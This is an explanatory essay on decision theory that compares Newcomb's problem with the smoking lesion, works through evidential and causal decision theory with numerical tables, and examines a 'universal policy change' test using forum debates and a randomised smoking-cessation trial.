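# Universal policy change as a test for separating Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion

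## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, and why they seem to differ

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when unsure of the outcome. In both, an earlier event has already settled whether a person gets a very large prize, and she decides only whether to take a small, certain gain as well. People who take the small gain miss the large prize far more often than people who leave it, although taking the small gain does not cause them to miss the prize.

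Many people want to forgo the small gain in Newcomb's problem but take it in the smoking lesion. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1970s about whether anyone can consistently do both. One proposal for telling the problems apart is to imagine a universal policy change, in which everyone who faces a problem starts to behave differently, and ask whether they would then get the large prizes.

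### Newcomb's problem

A woman stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor studied her and predicted which she would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all this, and also that the predictor has been right about people in her position 99% of the time.

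| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick wrote only that the prediction would "almost certainly" be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the figure of 99% accuracy in *Functional Decision Theory*.

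*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states some important conditions that other writers often leave tacit. The predictor must be accurate both among people who take one box and among people who take two. If nearly everyone takes two, a predictor could write "two boxes" every time and have an excellent overall record with no skill. The woman has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she may change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one episode, so she has no reputation to build. Nothing she knows about herself, including which way she is currently leaning, gives her reason to think the predictor is more or less reliable in her case.

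The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1 million, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box is already either full or empty. The woman gets whatever is in it on either choice, so her choice controls only whether she gets another $1,000. In the course notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz strengthens this argument by imagining a friend who helped prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The woman can predict this advice without seeing the signal, and it seems odd for her to ignore it merely because the friend does not exist.

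In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only one. Neal's paper opens with the remark that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

### The smoking lesion

By the 1950s it was becoming widely known that smokers get lung cancer much more often than other people. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged serious consideration of the idea that smoking was not the cause. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes the hypothesis that a bad variant of some gene makes its carriers more likely to smoke and, independently, more likely to develop cancer. Tobacco companies promoted the idea, and the philosopher Reuben Stern calls his own version of the case "Big Tobacco's Dream". The hypothesis is false, because smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers found it useful to imagine a world where it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares credit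 the version with a lesion in place of a gene to Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980.

Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 10,000 have the lesion. The lesion makes people like smoking, and 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. It also causes cancer, which 99% of carriers get, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself does no harm.

| | Smokers | Abstainers | Everyone |
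|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 1,800 (1,782 get cancer) | 200 (198 get cancer) | 2,000 (1,980 get cancer) |
| Without the lesion | 800 (8 get cancer) | 7,200 (72 get cancer) | 8,000 (80 get cancer) |
| Everyone | 2,600 (1,790 get cancer) | 7,400 (270 get cancer) | 10,000 (2,060 get cancer) |

In the bottom row, about 69% of smokers get cancer, against fewer than 4% of abstainers. In the two rows above it, the cancer rate is 99% among carriers and 1% among people without the lesion, whether or not they smoke. The whole difference in the bottom row arises because most smokers are carriers and hardly any abstainers are. The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the two go together although neither causes the other. Statisticians say that the lesion "screens off" smoking from cancer, because someone who already knows whether a person has the lesion learns nothing more about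 her cancer risk from seeing her smoke.

One member of this population is deciding whether to smoke. She knows the figures, but she cannot tell whether she has the lesion and cannot do anything about it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000, on the same scale as the dollars in Newcomb's problem. Should she smoke?

Opinion is far less divided on the smoking lesion than on Newcomb's problem. In the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz observes that intuitions about the boxes are notoriously split, while almost everyone thinks it would be a mistake to give up smoking for such a reason. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, reports that almost everyone would choose the counterpart of two-boxing in the less fantastic cases generally. If nearly everyone would smoke and a sizeable minority would take one box, many people must favor both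 smoking and one-boxing.

### Two theories and their verdicts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To apply it, a person works out how probable each outcome is given that she performs the act, multiplies each probability by the worth of the outcome, and adds up:

V(act) = sum over states of P(state | act) × worth of the act in that state

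The vertical bar means "given". In Newcomb's problem, the relevant states are a full box and an empty one, and the probabilities come from the predictor's record.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, because one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. In the lesion case, the probabilities come from the bottom row of the population table. There, 810 of the 2,600 smokers and 7,130 of the 7,400 abstainers avoid cancer.

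- Smoking: 1,000 + (810 ÷ 2,600) × 1,000,000 = about 312,500
- Abstaining: (7,130 ÷ 7,400) × 1,000,000 = about 963,500

A follower of EDT therefore abstains. The particular numbers hardly matter to either verdict. Since the large prize is worth a thousand times the small gain, EDT favours giving up the small gain whenever doing so goes with a probability of the large prize that is more than 0.1 percentage points higher. The difference is 98 points in Newcomb's problem and about 65 in this population. Even a predictor with an accuracy of 50.1% would be enough for EDT to favour one-boxing.

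Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Its defenders have written it down in several ways. Gibbard and Harper begin from the thought that a person facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. A formula that David Lewis gave in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reproduces, is the easiest to compute with. Divide the possibilities according to the facts that the act cannot influence, and weight each by its plain probability, without conditioning on the act:

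U(act) = sum over states of P(state) × worth of the act in that state

In Newcomb's problem, the state is the content of the opaque box. If the box holds the million with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

In the lesion case the state is the lesion. A carrier has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, so she can expect 11,000 if she smokes and 10,000 if she abstains. Someone without the lesion can expect 991,000 if she smokes and 990,000 if she abstains. A fifth of the population carries the lesion, which gives:

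- Smoking: 0.2 × 11,000 + 0.8 × 991,000 = 795,000
- Abstaining: 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 990,000 = 794,000

A follower of CDT smokes. CDT and EDT use the same values for each act, both for a carrier and for someone without the lesion, and differ only in how heavily they weight the possibility of being a carrier. Under CDT the weight is 20% for both acts, because smoking does not cause the lesion. Under EDT it is 69% for smoking (1,800 carriers among 2,600 smokers) and less than 3% for abstaining (200 carriers among 7,400 abstainers), because smoking would be evidence that the person already has the lesion.

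The formulas above follow Gibbard and Harper's notation, in which V, for value, measures an act's worth as news, and U, for utility, measures its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. They argued that U is the genuine measure of expected utility. Lewis criticized EDT more harshly, as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

### The same problem under two descriptions

Both CDT verdicts rest on the principle of dominance. Eells states a version that makes the causal condition explicit. Suppose a person must perform either act A or act B, her choice does not causally affect which of two states obtains, and she is better off with A in either state. Then she should do A. The causal condition is essential. A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather not have spent the evening studying, ignores this condition, since studying affects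 whether she passes. The condition does hold for the woman in front of the boxes and the woman deciding whether to smoke. Their acts do not affect which state obtains, and each can gain the extra thousand in either state.

Besides dominance, the two problems share a common-cause structure. An accurate predictor has detected something about the woman, a disposition or habit of thought, that existed before the prediction and later influences her choice. This disposition is a common cause of the prediction and the choice, just as the lesion is a common cause of cancer and smoking.

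| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Her disposition when the predictor studied her | Whether she has the lesion |
| What it produces besides her act | The prediction, and so a full or empty box | Cancer or its absence |
| Large prize | $1,000,000 | Escaping cancer, worth 1,000,000 |
| Act that takes the small gain | Two-boxing | Smoking |
| Act that leaves it | One-boxing | Abstaining |
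| Better act under EDT | One-boxing | Abstaining |
| Better act under CDT | Two-boxing | Smoking |

Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the idea to Gibbard and Harper, translate a probability model of Newcomb's problem into one of the smoking lesion. They rename the variables one by one (the disposition becomes the lesion, the empty box becomes death, and so on) and leave every number unchanged. In their version, the correlation between act and prize is equally strong in both problems. In the population of 10,000, it is weaker in the smoking lesion because some carriers abstain and some people without the lesion smoke. This changes the margin between the options but not EDT's ranking of them, and it is why EDT values smoking at 312,500 and two-boxing at only 11,000.

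The argument for taking one box because one-boxers end up rich has an awkward parallel in the smoking lesion, where abstainers end up healthy. An average abstainer in this population does better than an average smoker by some 651,000, but hardly anyone regards that as a reason to abstain. The usual explanation is that smoking did not make the smokers ill. Most of those who fell ill had the lesion, and abstaining would have deprived them of a pleasure without preventing their illness. Two-boxers explain their own poverty in the same way. Schwarz's notes illustrate this reply with two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde", that pay according to hair colour. A person who presses the button matching her own hair gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark-haired. Those who press "blonde" do far better on average, but a dark-haired person who presses "dark" has made no mistake,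 since the million was never available to her.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) concludes from this parallel that a rational agent cannot both one-box and smoke. To be consistent, she must either two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends, or one-box and abstain, as EDT recommends. We can reconstruct the reasoning from how each theory evaluates acts. EDT considers how her act correlates with the large prize, which favours giving up the thousand in both problems. CDT considers only what her act causes, and taking the thousand leaves her a thousand better off in both.

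Defenders of CDT are content with that result. They endorse smoking, reject one-boxing, and regard Newcomb's predictor as someone who rewards irrationality. They think abstaining from smoking is plainly silly, and that one-boxing is silly by analogy.

Some defenders of EDT deny that a rational person would ever find smoking to be bad news. According to their argument, the "tickle defence", the lesion presumably gets people to smoke by giving them an urge, which a person can usually notice. If she feels the urge, she can already infer that she probably has the lesion, and whether she then smokes tells her nothing more. If the urge reveals the lesion for certain, a woman who feels it faces a 99% risk of cancer whether or not she smokes. EDT then values smoking at 11,000 and abstaining at 10,000, so she smokes. Jeffrey makes a similar point with different numbers. In his version of Fisher's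 case, a smoker who is unsure about the gene faces a cancer probability of 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so quitting is the better news. If she becomes sure that she has the gene, or sure that she doesn't, continuing is the better news.

EDT therefore seems able to give both popular answers. The predictor stays reliable however well the woman knows herself, so she takes one box. In the smoking case, self-knowledge removes the evidence of cancer that smoking would otherwise give, so she smokes. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, endorses this tickle defence, but not every evidentialist who wants both answers can use it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the version Eells developed also leads to two-boxing, which Eells thought correct. The defence also requires the smoker to know her own desires. Schwarz sees no good reason to demand that of a rational person, because EDT requires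 her to choose the act that is best by her beliefs and desires, and she can do that without knowing what they are. If the urge is hidden from her, or the lesion works without producing a noticeable urge, smoking is evidence of cancer again and the two problems are parallel as before.

The member of the population of 10,000 is in that position. She has only the figures in the table to go on, so the tickle defence doesn't help her. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think she should smoke, and that she should take one box if she ever meets the predictor. They write that the agent who one-boxes and smokes is the one we would expect to do best, measured by average earnings over many encounters with both problems. They trace the difference to the predictor's having modelled the agent's reasoning, which no lesion does, and they built functional decision theory around that contrast. The predictor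 and the lesion both act before the choice, can't be affected by it, and leave a strong correlation between the choice and the outcome. Someone who feels that they are different sorts of thing, but isn't ready to adopt a new decision theory, therefore needs to say what further difference there is and why it should bear on what one person does.

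## The test stated and worked through

That difference may lie in what would have happened if everyone had behaved differently all along. If everyone had one-boxed, the predictor would have filled almost every box, whereas if everyone had abstained from smoking, the lesion would have been just as common and caused as much cancer. The test of universal policy change is based on this contrast, but it needs some rules before it gives definite answers.

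### The rules

The test compares two policies, A and B, in a population whose members all face the same problem. A policy is a rule saying what an agent does in a kind of situation, in place before the situation arises, such as "take only the opaque box" or "don't smoke". Suppose that everyone follows A, then suppose instead that everyone follows B, and work out the average outcome each time:

W(policy) = sum over states of (share of people in that state if everyone follows the policy) × (worth of the policy's act in that state)

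As in CDT, the states are whether the box is full or empty and whether the lesion is present or absent. A problem passes the test if the share of people in each state differs between A and B. Each person's box or brain is already fixed when she chooses, but in a problem that passes, the number of full boxes (or lesions) depends on which policy people follow.

People care about the outcome, but the test looks at the earlier state because the puzzle concerns acts that have no effect on the large prize. In these cases, a change of policy can affect the prize only through the earlier state. In the real world, smoking does cause lung cancer, so universal abstention would prevent a great many deaths. CDT and EDT both recommend quitting in that case, and no special test is needed to see why.

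The policy change has to come before the prediction, so that the predictor studies people who already have the new policy. In the smoking lesion, the change likewise comes before the lesion forms.

The mechanism that fills the boxes or produces the lesions also has to keep working as it does now. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* suggests that the predictor might reason from something like a scan of a person's brain. In that case, the test keeps the scanner and the reasoning the same and changes the people being scanned. Suppose the lesion is an accident of birth that affects one person in five, whatever they go on to do. It would still affect one in five if everyone abstained.

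Someone could instead hold the correlation fixed by assuming that abstainers and smokers would keep their current cancer rates, however many people were in each group. In the population of 10,000, that would give about 365 cancers if everyone abstained and about 6,885 if everyone smoked. The smoking lesion would then look just like Newcomb's problem, and the test would only repeat EDT's verdicts. Universal abstention might also be evidence that fewer people have the lesion, which is a real difficulty, but the test as defined here sets it aside by stipulation.

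We can't infer how a predictor works from its good record. If everyone became a one-boxer, the unskilled predictor that always writes "two boxes" would still write it, and nobody would get the million. That version of Newcomb's problem fails the test, which is one more reason to require accuracy among both one-boxers and two-boxers, as Neal does.

### The counts

Suppose 10,000 people face a predictor that is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. If they all one-box, it fills 9,900 boxes and wrongly leaves 100 empty, so they receive $9.9 billion in total. If they all two-box, it wrongly fills 100 boxes and leaves 9,900 empty, so they receive $110 million in total.

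In the smoking lesion, 2,000 people have the lesion under either policy, so 2,060 get cancer whether everyone smokes or no one does.

| | Everyone one-boxes | Everyone two-boxes | Everyone abstains | Everyone smokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the favourable state (full box, no lesion) | 9,900 | 100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| People who get the large prize | 9,900 | 100 | 7,940 | 7,940 |
| Average outcome | 990,000 | 11,000 | 794,000 | 795,000 |

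Newcomb's problem passes the test and the smoking lesion fails it. If we also use the averages to rank the policies, one-boxing beats two-boxing by 979,000 and smoking beats abstaining by 1,000, which are the answers many people already wanted.

The averages for the boxes are the ones EDT gives, and the averages for smoking are the ones CDT gives. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers however many there are, so converting everybody to one-boxing doesn't change EDT's weights. Converting everybody to abstaining does change them in the smoking case. Fewer than 3% of present-day abstainers have the lesion, but only because most carriers smoke. Once the carriers abstain too, 20% of abstainers have it. The cancer rate among abstainers then rises from under 4% to 20.6% because the carriers are now counted among them, although nobody has fallen ill who would otherwise have been well.

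The result is the same if we start from a mixed population. Suppose 5,000 people now take one box and 5,000 take both. The predictor fills 4,950 boxes for the one-boxers and 50 for the two-boxers, so 5,000 people have a full box. If everyone took one box, 4,900 more people would have a full box, and if everyone took both, 4,900 fewer would. In the smoking population, if everyone abstained, the 2,600 people who currently smoke would lose the pleasure of smoking and none of them would be saved, so the average outcome would fall by 260.

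A problem can pass the test even if the policy of giving up the small gain does worse on average. In a population of 10,000, a predictor with an accuracy of 50.02% would fill 5,002 boxes if everyone one-boxed and 4,998 if everyone two-boxed. The problem passes because the number of full boxes differs. But the extra $4 million from universal one-boxing comes to only $400 per person, while two-boxing brings everyone $1,000. Universal two-boxing does better on average until the accuracy reaches 50.05%. The test therefore contains two comparisons, one of states and one of average payoffs. The distinction doesn't matter in the usual versions of the problems, because the prize is so large and the predictor so accurate.

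The test can compare more than two policies. According to the wiki entry, Newcomb originally specified that the predictor would leave the opaque box empty for anyone who tried to decide by tossing a coin. If the predictor always spots coin-tossers and everyone tosses a coin, every opaque box will be empty. Half the population also takes the transparent box, so the average payoff is $500, which is even lower than under universal two-boxing.

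The entry also stipulates that for every dollar the predictor uses, it adds a dollar's worth of pollution-free electricity to the world economy, so the prizes are new wealth that nobody else has to pay for. This usually doesn't matter when one person is choosing, but it matters when everyone changes policy, because $9.9 billion in new banknotes might leave each million worth less than before. The table assumes that a full box is worth the same to its owner however many other people have one.

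### Where people have stated the test

The test comes up in arguments on LessWrong, an internet forum. In March 2017 a user called entirelyuseless posted *Alien Implant: Newcomb's Smoking Lesion*, a parable meant to show that the two problems are the same. In the story, everyone has a device in the brain with a dial set to one of two positions. People with the dial in the first position smoke and die of cancer, and people with it in the second do neither. Scientists can't tell whether the device predicts the choice by reading the brain, as Newcomb's predictor does, or causes the choice, as the lesion does. The poster thought it made no difference, because not smoking was the winning choice either way.

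A commenter replied that whether the device forecasts choices or only writes them makes all the difference. If it forecasts them and everyone stops smoking, no one dies, just as, in the commenter's words, "If everyone one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, everyone gets rich." If the device only writes choices, a fixed part of the population has the dial in the deadly position, so "If everyone stopped smoking immediately, the exact same people will die as before." The commenter argued that, with the number of deaths fixed, a person who saved herself by abstaining would have to condemn someone else in her place, which obviously doesn't happen.

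In reply, entirelyuseless pointed out that the test's result depends on when the change happens. Suppose that after the predictor has filled the boxes, a second being, whom the predictor could not foresee, reverses everybody's decision. People can then take one box and find nothing. In a population of 10,000 confirmed two-boxers, the predictor has already filled 100 boxes by mistake and left the rest empty. Turning everyone into a one-boxer leaves 100 full boxes and lowers the average payoff from $11,000 to $10,000. With a late and unforeseen change, Newcomb's problem fails the test just as the smoking lesion does. The poster argued that someone who persuades smokers to act against their dials is doing the same thing as this second being, so it is unfair to allow an early change for the boxes and only a late one for smoking.

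That is a fair demand, and the rules above meet it by putting the change early in both problems. An early change still does nothing for the people with the lesion, as long as the lesion strikes one person in five regardless. The poster rejected that condition and argued that a world where persuaders succeed might also be one where people are born with safer dials.

The commenter's own example shows that a policy change can count as "early" even if it comes years after the forecast, provided the forecast took account of it. The commenter claimed that someone who taught people timeless decision theory (a forerunner of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory) could save lives in the forecasting version, because the device would have forecast the teaching along with everything else. Making the change before the predictor does its work is only the simplest way to ensure that the forecast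 takes account of it.

Users of the same forum had come close to the test in September 2009, while discussing an altered smoking lesion in which a gene makes every carrier smoke. One of them argued that if followers of EDT never smoke, teaching everyone EDT would rid the population of the gene, and concluded that the scenario made no sense. Another replied that the same objection applied to Newcomb's problem, since teaching everyone timeless decision theory would make the predictor fill the box every time. The first user saw nothing odd about that. The predictor examines how a person decides, so changing how the person decides changes the prediction, whereas the decision theory people later learn does not affect which genes they inherit. The exchange contains the whole contrast between the two mechanisms, but not the 2017 commenter's plain comparison of who gets rich and who dies.

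The closest familiar argument in print is the taunt about one-boxers' wealth that Lewis set out to answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. Lewis observed that one-boxers are moved by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers like himself are moved by what would happen if they acted otherwise with the contents of the box unchanged. The taunt compares people who already behave differently. Universal policy change also concerns what would happen, but if everyone changed policy at once and from an earlier starting point, so it can separate two problems that the taunt treats alike. The philosopher Preston Greene's later proposal to judge decision theories by a kind of experiment is closer to this test.

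### Fisher's hypothesis and the trials of quitting

What would happen if people in general stopped smoking was once a practical question. Fisher set out his genetic hypothesis in letters to *Nature* in 1958. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes had some influence on who smokes. If the genotype explained the whole association with cancer, a successful campaign against smoking would have deprived millions of people of a pleasure and prevented no lung cancer.

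Comparing how long people live after giving up smoking with how long people live if they carry on is not a reliable way to check this, because people who choose to quit may have been different to begin with. In the imaginary population, smoking is harmless, and 1,800 of the 2,600 smokers have the lesion. Since the lesion makes people like smoking, suppose that only 10% of the smokers who have it manage to quit, compared with half of those who don't. About 31% of the 580 quitters then get cancer, compared with about 80% of the 2,020 people who continue. Quitting therefore appears to give strong protection against cancer, even though it has no effect on anyone's risk.

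A randomised trial avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher divides the 2,600 smokers by lot into two groups of 1,300 and urges only one group to quit. Each group contains about 900 people with the lesion, and about 895 people in each group get cancer, however many of those urged to quit do so. The researcher must compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including those who were urged to quit and kept smoking. If she compares only the quitters with the rest, she is again comparing people who chose differently.

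The Lung Health Study was one such trial, which recruited 5,887 smokers at ten centres in the late 1980s. *The genetics of smoking in individuals with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* describes the participants as between 35 and 60 years old, smoking at least ten cigarettes a day, with mild to moderate lung disease. The investigators randomly assigned 1,964 of them to usual care, with no special help. The other two groups went through an intensive programme to stop smoking and received an inhaler containing either a drug that widens the airways (1,961 people) or a placebo (1,962 people).

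Anthonisen and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported the deaths in 2005, after up to 14.5 years of follow-up. Five years into the study, about 22% of the two programme groups had quit for good, against 5% of those in usual care. The death rate was 8.83 per 1,000 people a year in the programme groups and 10.38 in usual care, which is 18% higher. That estimate is rough because it rests on 731 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 37%.

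Drawing lots could not change anyone's genotype, which was fixed at conception. The lower death rate is therefore hard to explain unless the programme itself did some good, most obviously by getting people to stop smoking. Real smoking fails the test, as smoking in the lesion problem does, because the earlier state is the same under both policies. The difference in deaths comes from ordinary causation after the choice, which is stipulated not to occur in the smoking lesion.

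The trial is much less informative about lung cancer alone, which is what Fisher was writing about. *Systematic review of the epidemiological evidence comparing lung cancer risk in smokers* reports 240 lung cancer deaths among the participants. If quitting halves a smoker's risk of dying from the disease, the programme would have cut lung cancer deaths in its groups by only about 8%, because it persuaded only about 16 more people in every hundred to quit. With so few deaths, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. A trial that could force everyone in one group to stop would give a much clearer answer, and would be closer to the universal change in the thought experiment.

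## What "if everyone abstained" means when the lesion influences choice

In the thought experiment, everyone abstains without a researcher taking their cigarettes away, including people with a lesion that makes them more likely to smoke. In the population of 10,000, 2,000 people have the lesion and 90% of them smoke. If nobody smoked, at least one of those two facts would have to change, and whether the smoking lesion passes the test depends on which one changes.

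### Two ways to suppose that nobody smokes

Holding the mechanism fixed preserves the process that produces lesions, so there are still 2,000 carriers. The lesion no longer influences behaviour, and the number of cancers remains 2,060.

If we hold the correlation fixed, the abstainers' present cancer rate of 3.65% applies to everyone, which gives about 365 cases. But the lesion still gives 99% of carriers cancer, so the total can be that low only if the number of carriers falls to about 270. About 1,730 people who would have had the lesion must somehow not have it.

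| | Carriers | Cancers | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone abstains, mechanism fixed | 2,000 | 2,060 | 794,000 |
| Everyone smokes, mechanism fixed | 2,000 | 2,060 | 795,000 |
| Everyone abstains, correlation fixed | about 270 | about 365 | about 963,500 |
| Everyone smokes, correlation fixed | about 6,920 | about 6,885 | about 312,500 |

If we hold the correlation fixed, both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem pass the test, so it doesn't separate them. In Newcomb's problem, 9,900 boxes are full under universal one-boxing whether we hold the correlation or the mechanism fixed, because the predictor's accuracy is both the correlation and the way the mechanism works.

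The 1,730 missing carriers come from a reasonable inference. Suppose that each person independently has a 20% chance of carrying the lesion, so that we expect 2,000 carriers among 10,000 people. Someone who learns that a particular person abstains should lower that person's chance to 2.7%. If she learned the same about all 10,000 and reasoned the same way each time, she would expect only about 270 carriers. She is treating "everyone abstains" as evidence about who carries the lesion. Someone who holds the mechanism fixed instead treats it as a change imposed on the population and asks what would follow. EDT evaluates a single act as evidence, while CDT evaluates it as an imposed change.

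### Whether holding the mechanism fixed assumes CDT

A defender of EDT can therefore object that the test begs the question. It was supposed to reveal a difference between the two problems that both sides could recognise, but it does so by cutting the link from lesion to act, which is part of CDT's method for evaluating acts and not part of EDT's.

I think the complaint is weaker than it looks, because an evidentialist who takes the report seriously shouldn't arrive at 365. At the population's smoking rates, the chance that 10,000 people all happen to abstain is 0.74^10,000, which is less than 1 in 10^1,300.

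Anyone who heard that nobody in the population smoked would suspect a ban, a very high tax or an unusually effective campaign much sooner than luck. A shortage of carriers wouldn't explain it either, because one in ten people without the lesion smokes, so a population with no carriers would still have about 1,000 smokers. Whatever stopped those 1,000 people from smoking may well have stopped the carriers too, in which case the carriers' abstaining is no sign that they lack the lesion. Unless there is reason to think that the ban, tax or campaign works only on people without the lesion, the expected number of cancers is close to 2,060.

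Followers of EDT and CDT can also agree about what a real intervention would do. In the comments on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a LessWrong post, one reader suggests changing the tax on tobacco and watching the cancer rate to see whether smoking causes cancer. If a tax halved smaking among carriers and non-carriers alike, the number of smokers would fall from 2,600 to 1,300, but there would still be 2,060 cancers. EDT can accept this forecast. It disagrees with CDT about whether a woman deciding for herself should treat her own choice like a tax imposed from outside.

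Another commenter in the thread asked how one would rule out that taxes cause lesions. The reply was that knowledge of causes has to come in at some point, which is also true of the test. Holding the mechanism fixed requires beliefs about what produces lesions, but not the further view that a rational person should choose an act by its effects.

A lesion problem can also pass the test when the mechanism is held fixed. A commenter on the same post imagines an evil predictor that examines each embryo and, if it predicts the child will grow up to smoke, plants a lesion that causes cancer and has no other effect. If the predictor is right about 99% of smokers and 99% of abstainers, then in a population of 10,000, universal abstention leaves 100 people with lesions and universal smoking leaves 9,900. The commenter thought this story fit the usual statement of the smoking lesion, since the lesion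 is still correlated with both smoking and cancer. But it doesn't fit the version in which the lesion causes both, because the planted lesion doesn't influence whether anyone smokes.

A thesis of the philosopher Frank Ramsey could be used to defend the 2,060 without mentioning causes, but it wouldn't distinguish the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem. Weirich (2015) discusses the thesis in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book of the same name. It holds that a rational person who is deliberating must treat the acts she is considering as no evidence about her past. If that were right, no abstainer could treat her abstaining as evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. But the opaque box was also filled in the past, so the thesis would remove the evidence from both problems.

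Ahmed rejects the thesis, and one of his cases, which Weirich describes, makes it hard to accept. Alice must choose between two bets on whether the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't. The second wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. The first bet is $9 better either way, so CDT recommends it. But if Alice is confident that the past determines her choice, she can see that people who take the first bet lose $1 and people who take the second win $1. Her choice is therefore excellent evidence about the past, whichever bet she should take.

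### Persuading people whose dials are already set

The best argument for holding the correlation fixed comes from entirelyuseless, who told the parable of the dial in the brain. In one of the poster's examples, 10% of people have the dial in the deadly position, and dials have always matched behaviour. Suppose a campaigner tries to talk everyone out of smoking. Given the unbroken record, each person she persuades must have had a safe dial all along. She has moved no dials, and the poster agreed that nobody could. But the example does not require one in ten of the people born later to have a deadly dial. If the campaigner's successors persuade a whole generation, then everyone in that generation had a safe dial and none of them will die of cancer.

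On this view, the commenter who insisted that the same people would die had assumed a fixed death rate, which the story doesn't include, and ignored the story's one regularity. That is a fair point about the parable, which doesn't specify what sets the dials. But the view is harder to maintain once we ask why dials set at birth should match the results of a campaign that begins thirty years later.

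If the device foresaw the campaign, it is a forecaster, and the parable is a version of Newcomb's problem. If a deadly dial makes its owner immune to argument, the campaign fails with one person in ten, so not everyone abstains. If the campaigner can persuade people whatever their dials, she is acting from outside the mechanism, and the perfect match between dials and smoking ends when she first persuades someone with a deadly dial. The match could survive her success only if the deadly dials happened to die out just in time.

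A good enough predictor would have taken the campaign into account before filling the boxes. Lesions occur by chance at birth, not in response to a prediction, so when people's behaviour changes for a new reason, nothing makes the pattern of lesions match it.

The LessWrong post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* is an example of how holding a correlation fixed can go wrong. It discusses Newcomb's Soda, a problem Yudkowsky published in 2010. Each participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the drinker $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. The participant then picks an ice cream and gets $1,000 for picking vanilla. 90% of people pick the flavour that matches their soda. Yudkowsky remarked that a promise made before drinking is no evidence about which soda one will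 get. The post disagrees, arguing that the 90% match would still hold if all the participants bound themselves in advance, so they should bind themselves to chocolate.

The post stipulates, however, that each soda goes to half of the participants. If 10,000 people all commit to choosing chocolate, 5,000 of them drink the chocolate soda. For the match to stay at 90%, 9,000 would have to drink it, and nothing connects their commitments to how the sodas are handed out.

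### When the lesion works through desire

If the lesion makes people like cigarettes but doesn't otherwise affect their behaviour, universal abstention is easy to imagine. Carriers want to smoke but don't, just as people often forgo things they like. The same people still have the lesion, and the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears because there are no smokers.

A carrier who notices her urge to smoke can also use the tickle defence, and the same self-knowledge rules out the figure of 365. If the urge reveals the lesion, a survey of urges would find 2,000 carriers before anyone decided whether to smoke, and news that everyone had abstained wouldn't reduce the number of carriers. In this version, an evidentialist who knows everyone's desires expects 2,060 cancers, as a causalist does.

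Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" as an explanation of why nearly everyone would smoke. People may simply be reasoning about causes, with the defence added afterwards to keep causes out of the explanation. He also discusses Ahmed's remark that someone who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, because her act no longer gives her any new evidence about the lesion and so the two theories don't disagree.

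Ahmed suggests that even if she can't sense her desire to smoke, she can infer it while deliberating, as she becomes confident that she will smoke. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz answers that this inference comes either too early or too late. While she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain, smoking is no news, but she has already made up her mind, and EDT can't put a value on abstaining because it would have to condition on something to which she gives zero probability.

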